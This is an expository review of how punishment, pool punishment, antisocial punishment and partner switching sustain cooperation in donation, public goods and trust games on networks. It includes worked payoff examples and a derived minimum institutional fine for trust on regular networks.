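# Punishment and partner switching as ways to sustain cooperation among self-interested learning agents on networks

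## The cooperation problem, networks, and the two remedies

In game theory, an agent cooperates when it gives up some of its own payoff so that another agent gains. Biologists, economists and computer scientists all study how cooperation survives among agents that pursue only their own payoff. Such an agent often does best by accepting help without giving any, but if every agent does this, the population ends up worse off than if everyone had cooperated. These situations are called social dilemmas, and common examples involve fishing quotas, taxes and carbon emissions. A large share of the research is on two remedies: punishment, which lowers the payoff of agents that exploit others, and partner switching, which lets agents leave those that exploit them.

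### Three games

The donation game is the simplest social dilemma. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives the partner b, where b is larger than c; defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent's own payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 0 |

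In either column the agent earns 1 more by defecting, because it keeps c and its choice has no effect on what the partner gives. Defection therefore dominates, meaning it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Two agents who both defect get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. An agent that gives up c is called a cooperator, and one that takes the benefit without giving up c is called a defector.

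The donation game is one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which includes every two-player game with the same ranking of payoffs. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, write the ranking as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Here the values are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, use a different scale. They add c to every entry, which removes the negative number without changing the difference in payoff between the two choices.

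The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member may pay c into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor larger than 1 but smaller than the size of the group, and all members get equal shares whether they paid or not. Suppose there are four members, the factor is 2 and c = 1. Each unit paid in returns 2 to the group but only 0.5 to the payer. If all four pay, each gains 1. If one holds back, that member gains 1.5 and the three payers gain 0.5 each. Free-riders are also harder to respond to in a group, since a member who stops paying in protest hurts the other payers as much as the free-rider.

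In the trust game the two players move in turn and only the first is exposed. Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020), in *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, describe the original version, which the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe proposed in 1995. An investor holds one unit of money and may send any part of it to a trustee; the amount triples on the way; the trustee may return any part. If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half, both finish with 1.5. In a single anonymous encounter a self-interested trustee returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. (People in experiments regularly send money and return it all the same.)

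Lim and Capraro (2021), in *A Synergy of Institutional Incentives and Networked Structures in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, use a simpler version that is easier to analyse, in which the investor either trusts the trustee or doesn't. If the investor doesn't, both players get 0. If the trustee honours the trust, both get r, a number between 0 and 1. If the trustee betrays it, the trustee gets 1 and the investor loses 1. Each agent is equally likely to play either role. In that paper, "antisocial agents" are trustees who betray trust. Trust seems to be a harder problem than contributing to a common pot. Lim and Masuda (2024), in *To Be a Truster or Not to Be*, compared a many-player trust game with the public goods game and found that prosocial behaviour evolved less readily in the trust game.

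### What a network changes

Theoretical work usually starts with a well-mixed population, in which anyone may meet anyone. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this idealisation as a very large number of agents matched at random with equal probability. Cooperators and defectors then meet the same mix of partners and receive the same benefits on average, so in the donation game defectors always earn c more. If agents copy whoever earns more, cooperation dies out.

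On a network, each agent is a node and interacts only with its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. An agent's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. In the evolutionary models, agents also copy only their neighbours, so a successful cooperator tends to be surrounded by agents that have copied it, forming clusters of cooperators.

On a square grid where every agent plays the donation game with four neighbours, with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator deep inside a cluster of cooperators earns 8. A cooperator on a straight edge of the cluster has three cooperating neighbours and earns 9 − 4 = 5, while the defector facing it has only one and earns 3. The defector therefore has reason to copy the cooperator, and the edge can advance. A cooperator at a corner has only two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, less than the 3 earned by the defector next to it. Evolutionary-game simulations on the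 EvoLudo site show this pattern, in which clusters expand along straight boundaries and shrink along ragged ones.

Clusters create assortment, meaning that cooperators meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance. Cooperators give up c and defectors do not, so cooperators do better than defectors only if the share of cooperators among their partners exceeds the share among defectors' partners by more than c/b, which is one third in the running example.

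Fixed networks often fall short of that. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues asked when a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population than it would be by chance. They assumed weak selection, meaning that the game only slightly affects who spreads. In their main model, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their success. On average, a cooperator competing for the place has one more cooperating neighbour than a rival defector. It gains b from that extra neighbour and loses c by helping each of its own k neighbours, so selection favours cooperation when b/c > k.

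The result depends heavily on how strategies spread. If agents instead choose between keeping their own strategy and copying a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to each strategy's success, the condition tightens to b/c > k + 2. If successful agents reproduce first and then displace a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperators. With b = 3 and c = 1, the earlier rule allows cooperation on a ring, where k = 2, but not on the square grid, and the imitation rule allows it on neither.

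Real social networks are much denser. Santos and colleagues cite average degrees from 2 to 170. The figure is about 30 for film actors who have worked together, so under the b/c > k rule, cooperation there would require benefits more than about thirty times the cost. Clustering helps even less in the trust game. Kumar and colleagues found that trust died out in well-mixed populations, on lattices and on random networks. It survived only on scale-free networks, where a few agents hold very many links, and only for some payoffs and when agents compared total earnings without correcting for the number of links.

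### How modelled agents adapt

Two families of rules govern how agents in these models change their behaviour, and they require different information.

Under imitation, an agent compares its payoff with another agent's and may copy that agent's strategy. In a common version, agent A picks a random neighbour B and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(payoff of B − payoff of A))). The probability is one half when the payoffs are equal and rises with B's lead, more sharply when β is larger. With β = 1, a lead of 2 makes A copy B 88% of the time. Santos and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main simulations, so a lead of 30 raises the probability only to about 54%. Kumar and colleagues used a setting equivalent to β = 10, so a lead of 0.5 raises it to about 99%. Lim and Capraro make the probability proportional to the payoff gap, and *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*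 (2008) includes a rule under which each agent copies its best-earning neighbour if that neighbour earns more. Because the update rule made such a difference in Ohtsuki and colleagues' results, a threshold from one such model can't safely be applied to another.

Reinforcement learning needs no view of anyone else's earnings. The agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards what has paid. In Q-learning it keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then picks at random in order to explore. After each action it revises the estimate:

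new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + δ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor, the weight the agent puts on future rewards. Suppose an agent's partner has just cooperated, and the agent values defecting at 5 and cooperating at 4. It defects and earns 3, but the partner then stops cooperating, and the agent's highest estimate for any action in this new situation is only 1. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the value of defecting becomes 5 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 1 − 5) = 4.89. If this keeps happening and the other estimates don't change, the value falls towards 3.9, and the agent switches to cooperating once it drops below 4. An agent with δ = 0 would never switch, because it would learn to value defecting at 3 and cooperating at 2 regardless of what came afterwards. Policy-gradient methods, the kind that Russell and colleagues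 analyse, adjust the probabilities of actions directly, according to the rewards that follow them.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that success under one kind of adaptation does not guarantee success under the other. They show that for Q-learners in a one-shot donation game, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each agent does the best it can. They also warn that simulations can mislead, because learners that begin with optimistic estimates and explore too little can keep cooperating even though defection would give them a higher payoff. For b = 3 and c = 1, this can happen whenever they explore less than about 42% of the time. Cooperation among learners can therefore start well above zero. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated about 47% of the time without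 punishment, so any effect of punishment has to be measured against that baseline.

### Punishment and partner switching

The simplest response to a defector is to defect in return, and this can be enough when the same two agents meet repeatedly. Geng and colleagues consider the strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and never again afterwards. It can sustain cooperation only if δ exceeds c/b, again one third in the example. There must also be no known last round, because rational players would defect in it, hence also in the round before, and so on back to the start. In many network models, however, an agent has a single strategy for all its neighbours, so it cannot defect against one exploiter without also defecting against the cooperators around it. Punishment and partner switching can both target the exploiter alone.

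Punishment lowers an agent's payoff in response to what it did. The target loses a fine f, and the punisher usually bears a cost g. In peer punishment, the punisher is the target's own partner in the game. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) call this direct punishment in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*. In third-party punishment, the punisher is an uninvolved agent. In institutional punishment, a central body imposes the fine, and the agents fund that body in advance or through a tax. Lim and Capraro, for example, have every agent pay the tax whether or not anyone betrays trust.

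Defecting saves c, so a fine makes defection unprofitable when the expected fine exceeds c. If c = 1, a fine of 4 imposed on three defections in ten is enough, because the expected loss is 1.2, but a fine of 2 imposed on four in ten is not. Punishment can also lower total payoff. If nobody receives the fine, a punisher who gives up 1 unit of payoff to take 2 from a defector destroys 3 units, more than the 2 that one act of cooperation creates when b = 3 and c = 1. A population can therefore have high cooperation without high total payoff.

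Punishment also creates its own dilemma. A second-order free-rider cooperates but leaves punishing to others, and so keeps the g that punishers spend. Agents can also punish cooperators, which is called antisocial punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi, who call it unjust punishment, argue that agents have a reason to do it when they compete to be chosen as partners, because fining a rival may make the punisher look better by comparison.

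Partner switching means ending one relationship and starting another. On a network it is also called rewiring, because the agent moves a link from one neighbour to someone else. Partner choice is the better term when an agent picks a particular partner, often by reputation. A switching rule that recurs throughout the literature is Out-for-Tat, in which an agent stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects. When both partners follow it, they stay together only as long as both cooperate.

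When a cooperator switches partners, the defector it leaves loses its future rounds with that cooperator. Russell and colleagues describe rewiring as a weak form of ostracism, because the defector remains free to find someone else. The size of the loss depends on who else is available and how fast links change compared with strategies. Models express this relative speed as the switching share w, the fraction of update events that change links rather than strategies. Santos and colleagues instead report W, the ratio of link updates to strategy updates. The conversion is w = W/(1 + W), so W = 4 means w = 0.8. If cooperators leave defectors quickly enough, they create the assortment that a fixed network provides only when it is sparse. Dasgupta and Musolesi hold that partner selection and reputation support cooperation in small groups but do little in large ones, where punishment is needed.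 Santos and colleagues tested switching in networks of 1,000 agents, so their results allow a direct check of this claim.

Evidence on the two remedies comes from four kinds of study. Evolutionary models, in which strategies spread by imitation, can give exact thresholds for fines, network degrees and switching shares, but the modeller chooses the available strategies in advance, so antisocial punishment cannot emerge in a model that excludes it. Reinforcement-learning models can let agents learn when to punish or leave, but the results may depend on learning rates and exploration. Experiments with people show how humans use these options, including out of spite or misjudgement, though only over few rounds and for small stakes. Experiments with language-model agents, in which a text-generating AI system plays the game from written instructions, show how particular systems behave under particular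 wordings. These systems have been trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness and revenge, so they may cooperate for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

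## Evolutionary models of punishment: who pays to punish, and whom

In a public goods game with five players, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so defecting saves 0.4. To make defection unprofitable, the punishers in a group must together fine each defector more than 0.4. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) sets the fine f at 1 and the cost to the punisher g at 0.3, so one punisher in the group is enough. Several later papers use the same numbers, which makes their results easier to compare. It is harder to explain why any self-interested agent would pay the 0.3.

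### Why punishers lose ground

Take a group of two punishers, two cooperators who never punish, and one defector. The four contributions grow to 12, so everyone receives 2.4.

| | Share of the pot | Contribution | Fines or cost of fining | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2.4 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Punisher | 2.4 | −1 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Defector | 2.4 | 0 | −2 | 0.4 |

Punishment deters defection here, since the defector would have earned 2 by contributing. But the cooperators, who are second-order free-riders, earn the most. They earn g more than the punishers for every defector in the group, and a larger fine does not close that gap. Agents who imitate high earners therefore copy cooperators more often than punishers, and the punishers dwindle until defecting again earns more than contributing. In a large well-mixed population with f = 1, this happens once punishers fall below 10%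 of the population, because a defector then meets fewer than 0.4 punishers on average among its four co-players.

Punishers cannot easily recover from there. A lone punisher among four defectors contributes 1, gets 0.6 back and spends 1.2 on fining them, so it ends with −1.6. The four defectors it fines end with −0.4 each, and defectors in all the other groups end with 0.

If the defectors disappear first, punishers are no longer at a disadvantage, because there is nobody left to fine. Cooperators and punishers both earn 2, and their numbers change only by chance, through neutral drift. In the population of 100 that Hauert and colleagues analysed, a single cooperator has a 1% chance of eventually replacing 99 punishers. Given enough time this will happen, and a single defector then has an 8% chance of taking over the cooperators, who do not punish. So a society of punishers that can keep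 defectors out can still collapse, even though no agent gains by giving up punishment.

A solution has to let punishers spread when they are rare and stop cooperators from replacing them afterwards. The proposals below differ in which of these they achieve.

### Clusters on a lattice

Cooperators earn more than punishers only when nearby punishers deter defectors for them, so separating the two strategies removes that advantage. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) simulated a public goods game with peer punishment on a square lattice. They began with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors, punishers and hypocrites, who defect but fine other defectors, placed at random. Defectors win when these four strategies compete in a well-mixed population.

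On the lattice, agents copied neighbours who earned more, and clusters soon formed. Defectors separated the clusters of cooperators from those of punishers, so each group competed directly with defectors. When the fine was high enough relative to the cost of imposing it, punishers resisted defectors better than cooperators did. Defectors replaced the cooperators, and punishers then replaced those defectors. Helbing and colleagues conclude that ordinary free-riders help to eliminate second-order free-riders. They also found that punishers take over much faster when agents occasionally change strategy at random, which keeps producing a few defectors.

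The outcome depends on the size of the fine. With a low multiplier and a low ratio of fine to cost, defectors eliminated everyone else. At intermediate values, punishers and defectors could coexist indefinitely. Hypocrites, who defect but punish other defectors, usually died out quickly because they bore the cost of punishing and were also fined. Where the cost of punishing was low, however, they could survive beside the punishers, exploiting their contributions while helping them against other defectors.

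Drift can still be a problem on the lattice. If high fines eliminate the defectors while some non-punishing cooperators remain, these cooperators and the punishers earn the same, and the borders between them move at random. Helbing and colleagues found that punishers eventually took over here too, because they already held most of the lattice when the defectors disappeared, but the process was extremely slow. Hauert (2007), in the interactive lattice simulations of *Reward & Punishment*, which use groups of three, describes the same stage as a frozen mixture in which non-punishing cooperators can make up as much as 80%. The two models use different updating rules, so their results need not agree, but Helbing and colleagues ran theirs for very long times and warn that slow change can look like stable coexistence.

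Hauert also found that the starting arrangement could decide whether defectors or the mixture won, but that a little reputation favours punishers. In one version, agents have a 10% chance of learning whether their co-players punish, and cooperators defect when they know they won't be punished. They then exploit non-punishing cooperators but not punishers, so punishers take over for most values of the multiplier. Punishers can even enforce contributions that return less than agents put in, which shows that punishment stabilises whatever behaviour punishers demand, whether or not it is useful.

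Vukov, Pinheiro and colleagues (2013), in *Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs*, studied the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks built to resemble real social networks, which a square grid does poorly. On these networks too, the effect of punishment depended strongly on how much of their own payoff punishers had to give up.

### The option to abstain

Hauert and colleagues modeled a well-mixed population of 100 agents who could abstain from the game. The model draws groups of five at random, and those who do not abstain play the public goods game. An abstainer gets a fixed income of 1, which is more than the 0 that players get when all defect and less than the 2 they get when all contribute. Agents tend to imitate higher earners and very rarely switch strategy at random.

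Abstention matters because it shrinks the groups. With a multiplier of 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 times its own contribution in a group of five, 0.75 in a group of four, 1 in a group of three and 1.5 in a pair. When most agents abstain and the few players meet in pairs, contributing is the better choice even without fines, and a punisher has at most one defector to fine. A population of defectors can therefore return to cooperation. Abstainers replace defectors because abstaining earns 1 and defecting among defectors earns 0, and contributors then replace abstainers. If these contributors are plain cooperators, groups grow, defectors return and the cycle begins again. If they are punishers, the cycle stops until drift brings plain cooperators back.

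Hauert and colleagues calculated how much of the time each strategy holds the population:

| Version of the game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Optional, without punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Optional, punishers fine defectors | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Optional, punishers fine abstainers too | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

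The figures are shares of time because random changes are so rare that nearly everyone has the same strategy at any given moment. The 72% therefore describes a population that still collapses now and then but keeps recovering. Abstention lets punishment get started but does not stop the drift. Forcing people to take part by punishing abstainers as well makes things worse, because punishers then lose a lot while they are rare and seldom get established.

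Fining second-order free-riders (cooperators who do not punish) is the obvious remedy for drift, but it made almost no difference in this model. Peer punishers can recognise these free-riders only when the group also contains a defector to punish, and when strategy changes are rare, all three types are seldom present together.

Abstaining resembles partner switching but is cruder. An abstainer gives up every partner at once for an income that depends on nobody else, whereas an agent that switches replaces one partner and keeps playing. Abstaining is also a remedy only where agents can live tolerably outside the game. Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example of a joint enterprise that nobody can leave, and their model predicts widespread defection in such cases.

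### Paying for punishment in advance

Peer punishers pay only when they meet a defector. In pool punishment, a form of institutional punishment, agents choose before the game whether to pay into a shared pool. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) compared the two systems in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*.

Pool punishment seems at first to be worse than peer punishment, because cooperators who stay out of the pool earn more than its members. If membership costs 0.3 and everyone contributes to the public good, a member earns 1.7 and a cooperator outside the pool earns 2. These cooperators therefore spread because of their higher payoff, whereas under peer punishment they and the punishers would both earn 2, and cooperators could spread only by luck. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and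 Traulsen, 2019) describes the cycle that results in the model of Sigmund and colleagues when the pool fines only defectors: pool members replace abstainers, cooperators replace pool members, defectors replace cooperators, and abstainers replace defectors.

*The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* (Ohdaira, 2022) supports the same conclusion with a direct comparison of peer punishment and a standard punishment pool on a network. It placed 1,000 agents on a one-dimensional lattice with four neighbours each, and used a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.3 for both systems. Punishers and cooperators ended up about equally common with peer punishment, whereas cooperators took over almost the whole population with the standard pool, though a few defectors survived.

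The pool's great advantage is that everybody can see who has paid. As Ohdaira summarises the argument of Sigmund and colleagues, this exposes second-order free-riders even when everyone contributes to the public good, so the pool can fine them too. If that fine exceeds the 0.3 they save, they earn less than those who pay into the pool, and there is no drift. However, everyone keeps paying when there is nobody to punish, and earns 1.7 where a society of peer punishers would earn 2. According to Ohdaira, Matjaž Perc likewise found in simulations that pools last in structured populations only if they also punish second-order free-riders. Sigmund states in lecture slides on this work that pool punishment, like peer punishment, emerges only if the game is voluntary.

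Ohdaira instead tried to cut the standing cost by having a punisher pay into the pool only when it earns less than its neighbours, with a probability that rises with the shortfall. Punishers thus stop paying when nobody is exploiting them. They outnumbered cooperators on the regular lattice and roughly equalled them in number on a random one, even though second-order free-riders are never fined under this rule.

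Salahshour (2021) argues in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* that a punishment pool can succeed in a well-mixed population with compulsory participation, provided it works like a second public good. Groups have nine members. A cooperator may pay 1 into the pool, and a second multiplier enlarges the payments. A chosen share of the total goes to punishing cooperators who did not pay, and the rest goes to punishing defectors. Suppose four members pay, three cooperate without paying and two defect. With a punishment multiplier of 5, the pool holds 20. If half is used against each kind of free-rider and divided equally among them, each non-paying cooperator loses 3.3 to save 1, and each defector loses 5. Because the members' payments fix the total, each free-rider loses more when there are fewer of them.

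Salahshour's results depend on that division. Punishment did not evolve if the pool spent too little on punishing second-order free-riders, or if it spent nearly everything on them. Between these extremes, punishers could take over the population. Hauert and colleagues found that fining second-order free-riders hardly mattered, but the different set-ups explain this apparent contradiction. Failure to contribute to a pool is visible even when the group has no defector, and Salahshour started with all the strategies in equal numbers, so many punishers and free-riders were present together. Because of that start, the result shows only that a well-supported pool can win, which is easier than growing from a handful of members.

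Salahshour also let defectors fund their own pool, which fined cooperators and defectors who did not pay. This antisocial pool won when fining was effective but the public good returned little. Cooperators who punished prevailed only when the punishment pool and the public good both had high returns. Very small contributions to the pool also favoured the antisocial pool, while contributions that were too large prevented either pool from evolving. On a square lattice where each agent had eight neighbours, punishment of any kind generally needed a higher return to evolve, but the cooperators' pool beat the defectors' pool over a much wider range of parameter values.

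### When anyone can punish anyone

Most models of punishment allow only cooperators to punish and only free-riders to be punished, although people in experiments sometimes fine cooperators. Rand and Nowak (2011) dropped that restriction in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*. In their version of the optional game, every agent chooses whether to cooperate, defect or abstain, and whether to punish each of those choices in others. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies, compared with four in the model by Hauert and colleagues.

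The results are averages over 100,000 random combinations of parameters, with the multiplier between 1 and 5, the cost of punishing between 0 and 5, and the fine between one and five times that cost. The population consisted of cooperators 34% of the time without punishment and 87% of the time when only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be punished. With all 24 strategies, the figure fell back to 34%, and it was below 50% in more than 98% of the combinations.

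The reason is the cycle that made abstention useful. Without punishment, defectors replace cooperators, abstainers replace defectors and cooperators replace abstainers. Agents can stop this cycle at any stage by fining the type that would replace them. Cooperators can fine defectors, defectors can fine abstainers and abstainers can fine cooperators. These three strategies were almost equally common, at 21%, 20% and 22%. Agents had good reason to punish, since a type that did not would lose to one that did, but the fines lowered average payoffs without raising cooperation. High cooperation survived mainly where the public good was very productive and punishment was very weak. In the combinations with more than 65% cooperation, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall.

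The weak point in Rand and Nowak's argument is the abstainer, who has supposedly withdrawn from the group. Yet abstainers account for about four fifths of all strategies that punish cooperators in their results. Rand and Nowak accept that this may seem strange, but reply that abstainers who seek out cooperators to punish do better than those who keep to themselves. This is true if abstainers can reach cooperators. As Ohdaira recounts, García and Traulsen answered in 2012 that cooperators who punish only defectors thrive again once abstainers are isolated, even if antisocial behaviour remains possible. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an agent outside an interaction can punish those inside it. Third-party punishment allows this, which gives Rand and Nowak's pessimism more force. Their pessimism also has force if nobody may abstain, because defectors who punish cooperators were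 always the most common type in the compulsory version of their model.

Networks also offer cooperators some protection from defectors who punish them. Ohdaira reports that Szolnoki and Perc added such defectors to a spatial public goods game. Where the multiplier on contributions was high enough for clustering to support cooperation, this antisocial punishment did not prevent it. Antisocial punishment survived only where the multiplier was low and punishers lost little payoff relative to the loss they inflicted.

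García and Traulsen returned to the question in 2019, this time for punishment pools. In their game, each of five players can contribute 1, which is tripled and shared among the other four players, so defecting saves the full 1. An agent may support a pool that fines defectors, a pool that fines cooperators, both or neither, and may also abstain from the game. Supporting a pool costs 0.7, and each supporter adds 1.5 to that pool's fine.

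When agents had to decide whether to contribute without knowing which pools existed, adding the antisocial pool lowered cooperation by 6 percentage points, even though few agents supported it at any one time. When agents could see the pools before deciding, most became opportunists, who contribute if there is a pool that fines defectors and defect otherwise. A minority supported that pool.

The payoffs determine the size of the minority. With a supporter in the group everyone contributes, so a supporter earns 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. An opportunist earns 3 − 1 = 2 if at least one of its four co-players is a supporter and 0 otherwise. If x is the share of opportunists, their average payoff is 2(1 − x⁴), which equals the supporters' 1.3 when x is about 0.77. The remaining 23% of the population support the pool, and the 73% of groups that include a supporter cooperate. If supporters become rarer,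 opportunists are more often in groups where nobody contributes, their average payoff falls below 1.3, and supporting the pool becomes attractive again. The opportunists are second-order free-riders, but unlike the cooperators in the earlier models, they cannot drive out those who pay without lowering their own payoff.

This arrangement is stable against any single newcomer. An agent that always contributes earns less than the opportunists whenever no pool exists, and one that always defects is fined. A supporter of the antisocial pool earns at most 3 − 0.7 − 1.5 = 0.8, which is less than 1.3. Cooperation does not require the option to abstain.

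This is the most encouraging answer to Rand and Nowak, though it concerns pool punishment rather than the peer punishment they studied, and its assumptions are generous. One supporter paying 0.7 is enough to fine every defector in the group, however many there are. By the same formula, a supporting minority of about 2% would secure cooperation in about two thirds of groups of 50, where one agent's payment of 0.7 could threaten as many as 49 others. Salahshour objects that in earlier pool models the same payment buys more punishment when there are more defectors, and instead limits the fines to what the members have paid for.

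*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) draws a general rule from the dispute, that a model should include every strategy as complex as those under study and let evolution eliminate the useless ones. It shows that leaving some out can inflate cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma too. By that standard, the 72% for punishers in the optional game should be read as a result about the four strategies chosen for that model. The punishers' victories on the lattice in Helbing and colleagues' work need the same caution, because that model includes no way to punish a cooperator.

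### Cheaper fines, and punishment beside reward

More recently, researchers have used models to look for ways to achieve the same deterrence at a lower cost to punishers. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) places cooperators, defectors and two kinds of punisher on a square lattice, where each agent plays in five overlapping groups of five. Conventional punishers always impose the same fine. Context-sensitive punishers double both the fine and their own cost in some groups. The paper compares two versions of this rule, one that applies the doubling where at least half the members contribute and one that applies it where fewer than half do.

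With a multiplier of 2.5 and a basic cost of 0.4, escalating in cooperative groups reduced defection once the basic fine reached about 0.46, compared with about 0.54 for escalating in defecting groups. The abstract presents this 15% difference as a saving over uniform fines, but the simulations compare two kinds of escalation. The gap narrows to about 10% when the lattice starts out divided into blocks of a single strategy.

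The cost to the punisher explains the direction of the result. In a group of five where most members contribute, a punisher has at most two defectors to fine, so doubling costs it at most 1.6. Where most defect, it has three or four to fine, so doubling costs 2.4 or 3.2, and any convert is unlikely to keep cooperating among so many defectors. At the edge of a cooperative cluster, each convert also makes the neighbouring groups more cooperative, which triggers escalation further along the edge. The saving is in the basic fine, but punishers who escalate still pay double, so a lower threshold does not by itself mean that the population spends less on punishment. Where the basic cost exceeded about 0.7, defection took over under both designs at this multiplier.

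Agents could also give up some of their own payoff to reward cooperators. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, let punishers and rewarders compete with plain cooperators and defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the exploited cooperator. They analysed a well-mixed population and simulated 10,000 agents on a square lattice, with and without an outside institution that could add to or subtract from the payoff of any type.

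Peer punishment raised cooperation more than peer reward did, but total payoff was higher with reward. A fine lowers both agents' payoffs, whereas a rewarder that gives up 0.6 to give a cooperator 3 raises their combined payoff by 2.4. But a rewarder gives up payoff every time it meets a cooperator, so it falls furthest behind plain cooperators when cooperation is common. A punisher then has almost no one to punish, so it earns about as much as a plain cooperator.

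Institutions can break the tie by paying the punishers. In the lattice simulations, cooperation rose most when punishers and rewarders both received a bonus. A bonus for plain cooperators had almost no effect because it did not fund deterrence. Central fines on defectors also raised cooperation, but fines on punishers, which a state might impose to suppress vigilantes, nearly eliminated it.

With g = 0.6, cooperation died out under every policy when the peer fine f was too small (0.4 or 1). Exploiting a cooperator yields 5 and mutual cooperation yields 3, so a peer fine must exceed 2 before a defector that meets a punisher does worse than it would by cooperating. At f = 3 the policies had different effects, but even central fines on defectors preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation, and some defectors survived in every long-run outcome that Nguyen and colleagues mapped.

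## A solved model of trust: how large a fine a network needs

A central institution can fine defectors even when no individual agent would choose to punish them, but it has to set the fine high enough. Lim and Capraro derived the minimum fine for the trust game, both in a well-mixed population and on regular networks, where every agent has the same number of neighbours. On most of these networks the minimum is lower than in a well-mixed population, and on some it is zero, but on a few it is higher.

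### Four strategies and one fine

Each agent acts as both investor and trustee, so a strategy has one rule for investing and another for responding to an investment. Full trusters invest and honour trust. Investing cheats invest but betray anyone who invests in them. Honest non-investors never invest but would honour trust, and non-investing cheats do neither. As before, each player gets r if the trustee honours trust, while betrayal gives the trustee 1 and the investor loses 1. The institution fines trustees who betray, and the expected fine is f.

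The table gives the row agent's payoff when two agents play once in each role, before any tax.

| | Full truster | Investing cheat | Honest non-investor | Non-investing cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full truster | 2r | r − 1 | r | −1 |
| Investing cheat | r + 1 − f | −f | r | −1 |
| Honest non-investor | r | r | 0 | 0 |
| Non-investing cheat | 1 − f | 1 − f | 0 | 0 |

Full trusters earn 2r from one another. An investing cheat among them earns r + 1 − f, where f is the fine, so full trust is stable in a well-mixed population only if f exceeds 1 − r. A smaller fine, above 1 − 2r, is enough to deter non-investing cheats in a population of full trusters. Without a fine, investing cheats replace full trusters, non-investing cheats exploit the investing cheats, and eventually nobody invests.

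### How the network changes the payoffs

Because copying creates clusters, a strategy's payoff against itself matters more on a network. Lim and Capraro capture this by correcting the payoff table, after which they can analyse the network as if it were a well-mixed population. For any two strategies A and B, they add the following to A's payoff against B and subtract it from B's payoff against A:

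(A's payoff against A − B's payoff against B) / (k − 2) + 3 × (A's payoff against B − B's payoff against A) / ((k + 3)(k − 2))

The first term reflects how well each strategy does against itself, and the second reflects which strategy earns more when the two meet. Both terms shrink as k grows, because an agent with many neighbours is almost in a well-mixed population. The correction is an approximation based on how often pairs of neighbours share a strategy, and it requires k to be at least 3.

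With r = 0.5, k = 4 and f = 0.25, full trusters earn 1 from each other and investing cheats earn −0.25 from each other, so the first term is 1.25/2 = 0.625. When the two meet, the truster gets −0.5 and the cheat 1.25, so the second term is −0.375. The correction is therefore 0.25, and it lowers the cheat's payoff against trusters from 1.25 to 1, exactly what trusters earn from each other. Any larger fine protects full trust. Cheating still raises a player's payoff in a single encounter, since it gains 0.5 and the fine takes only 0.25, but cheats lose out because they have other cheats as neighbours.

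For r between 4/11 and 2/3, the general condition for full trust is

f > [k(1 − r) − 3r + 1] / (k + 2)

Between two agents who both invest, the trust game is a donation game. Honouring trust costs the trustee c = 1 − r and is worth b = 1 + r to the investor, who gets r instead of losing 1. With these values the condition becomes f > c − b/(k + 2). *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) derived the same minimum for fines in the donation game. In effect, the network reduces the fine the institution must impose by b/(k + 2). If b/c exceeds k + 2, no fine is needed, as Ohtsuki and colleagues had found for this kind of imitation.

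| r | k | Fine needed if well-mixed | Fine needed on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 3 or 4 | 0.25 | none |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.07 |

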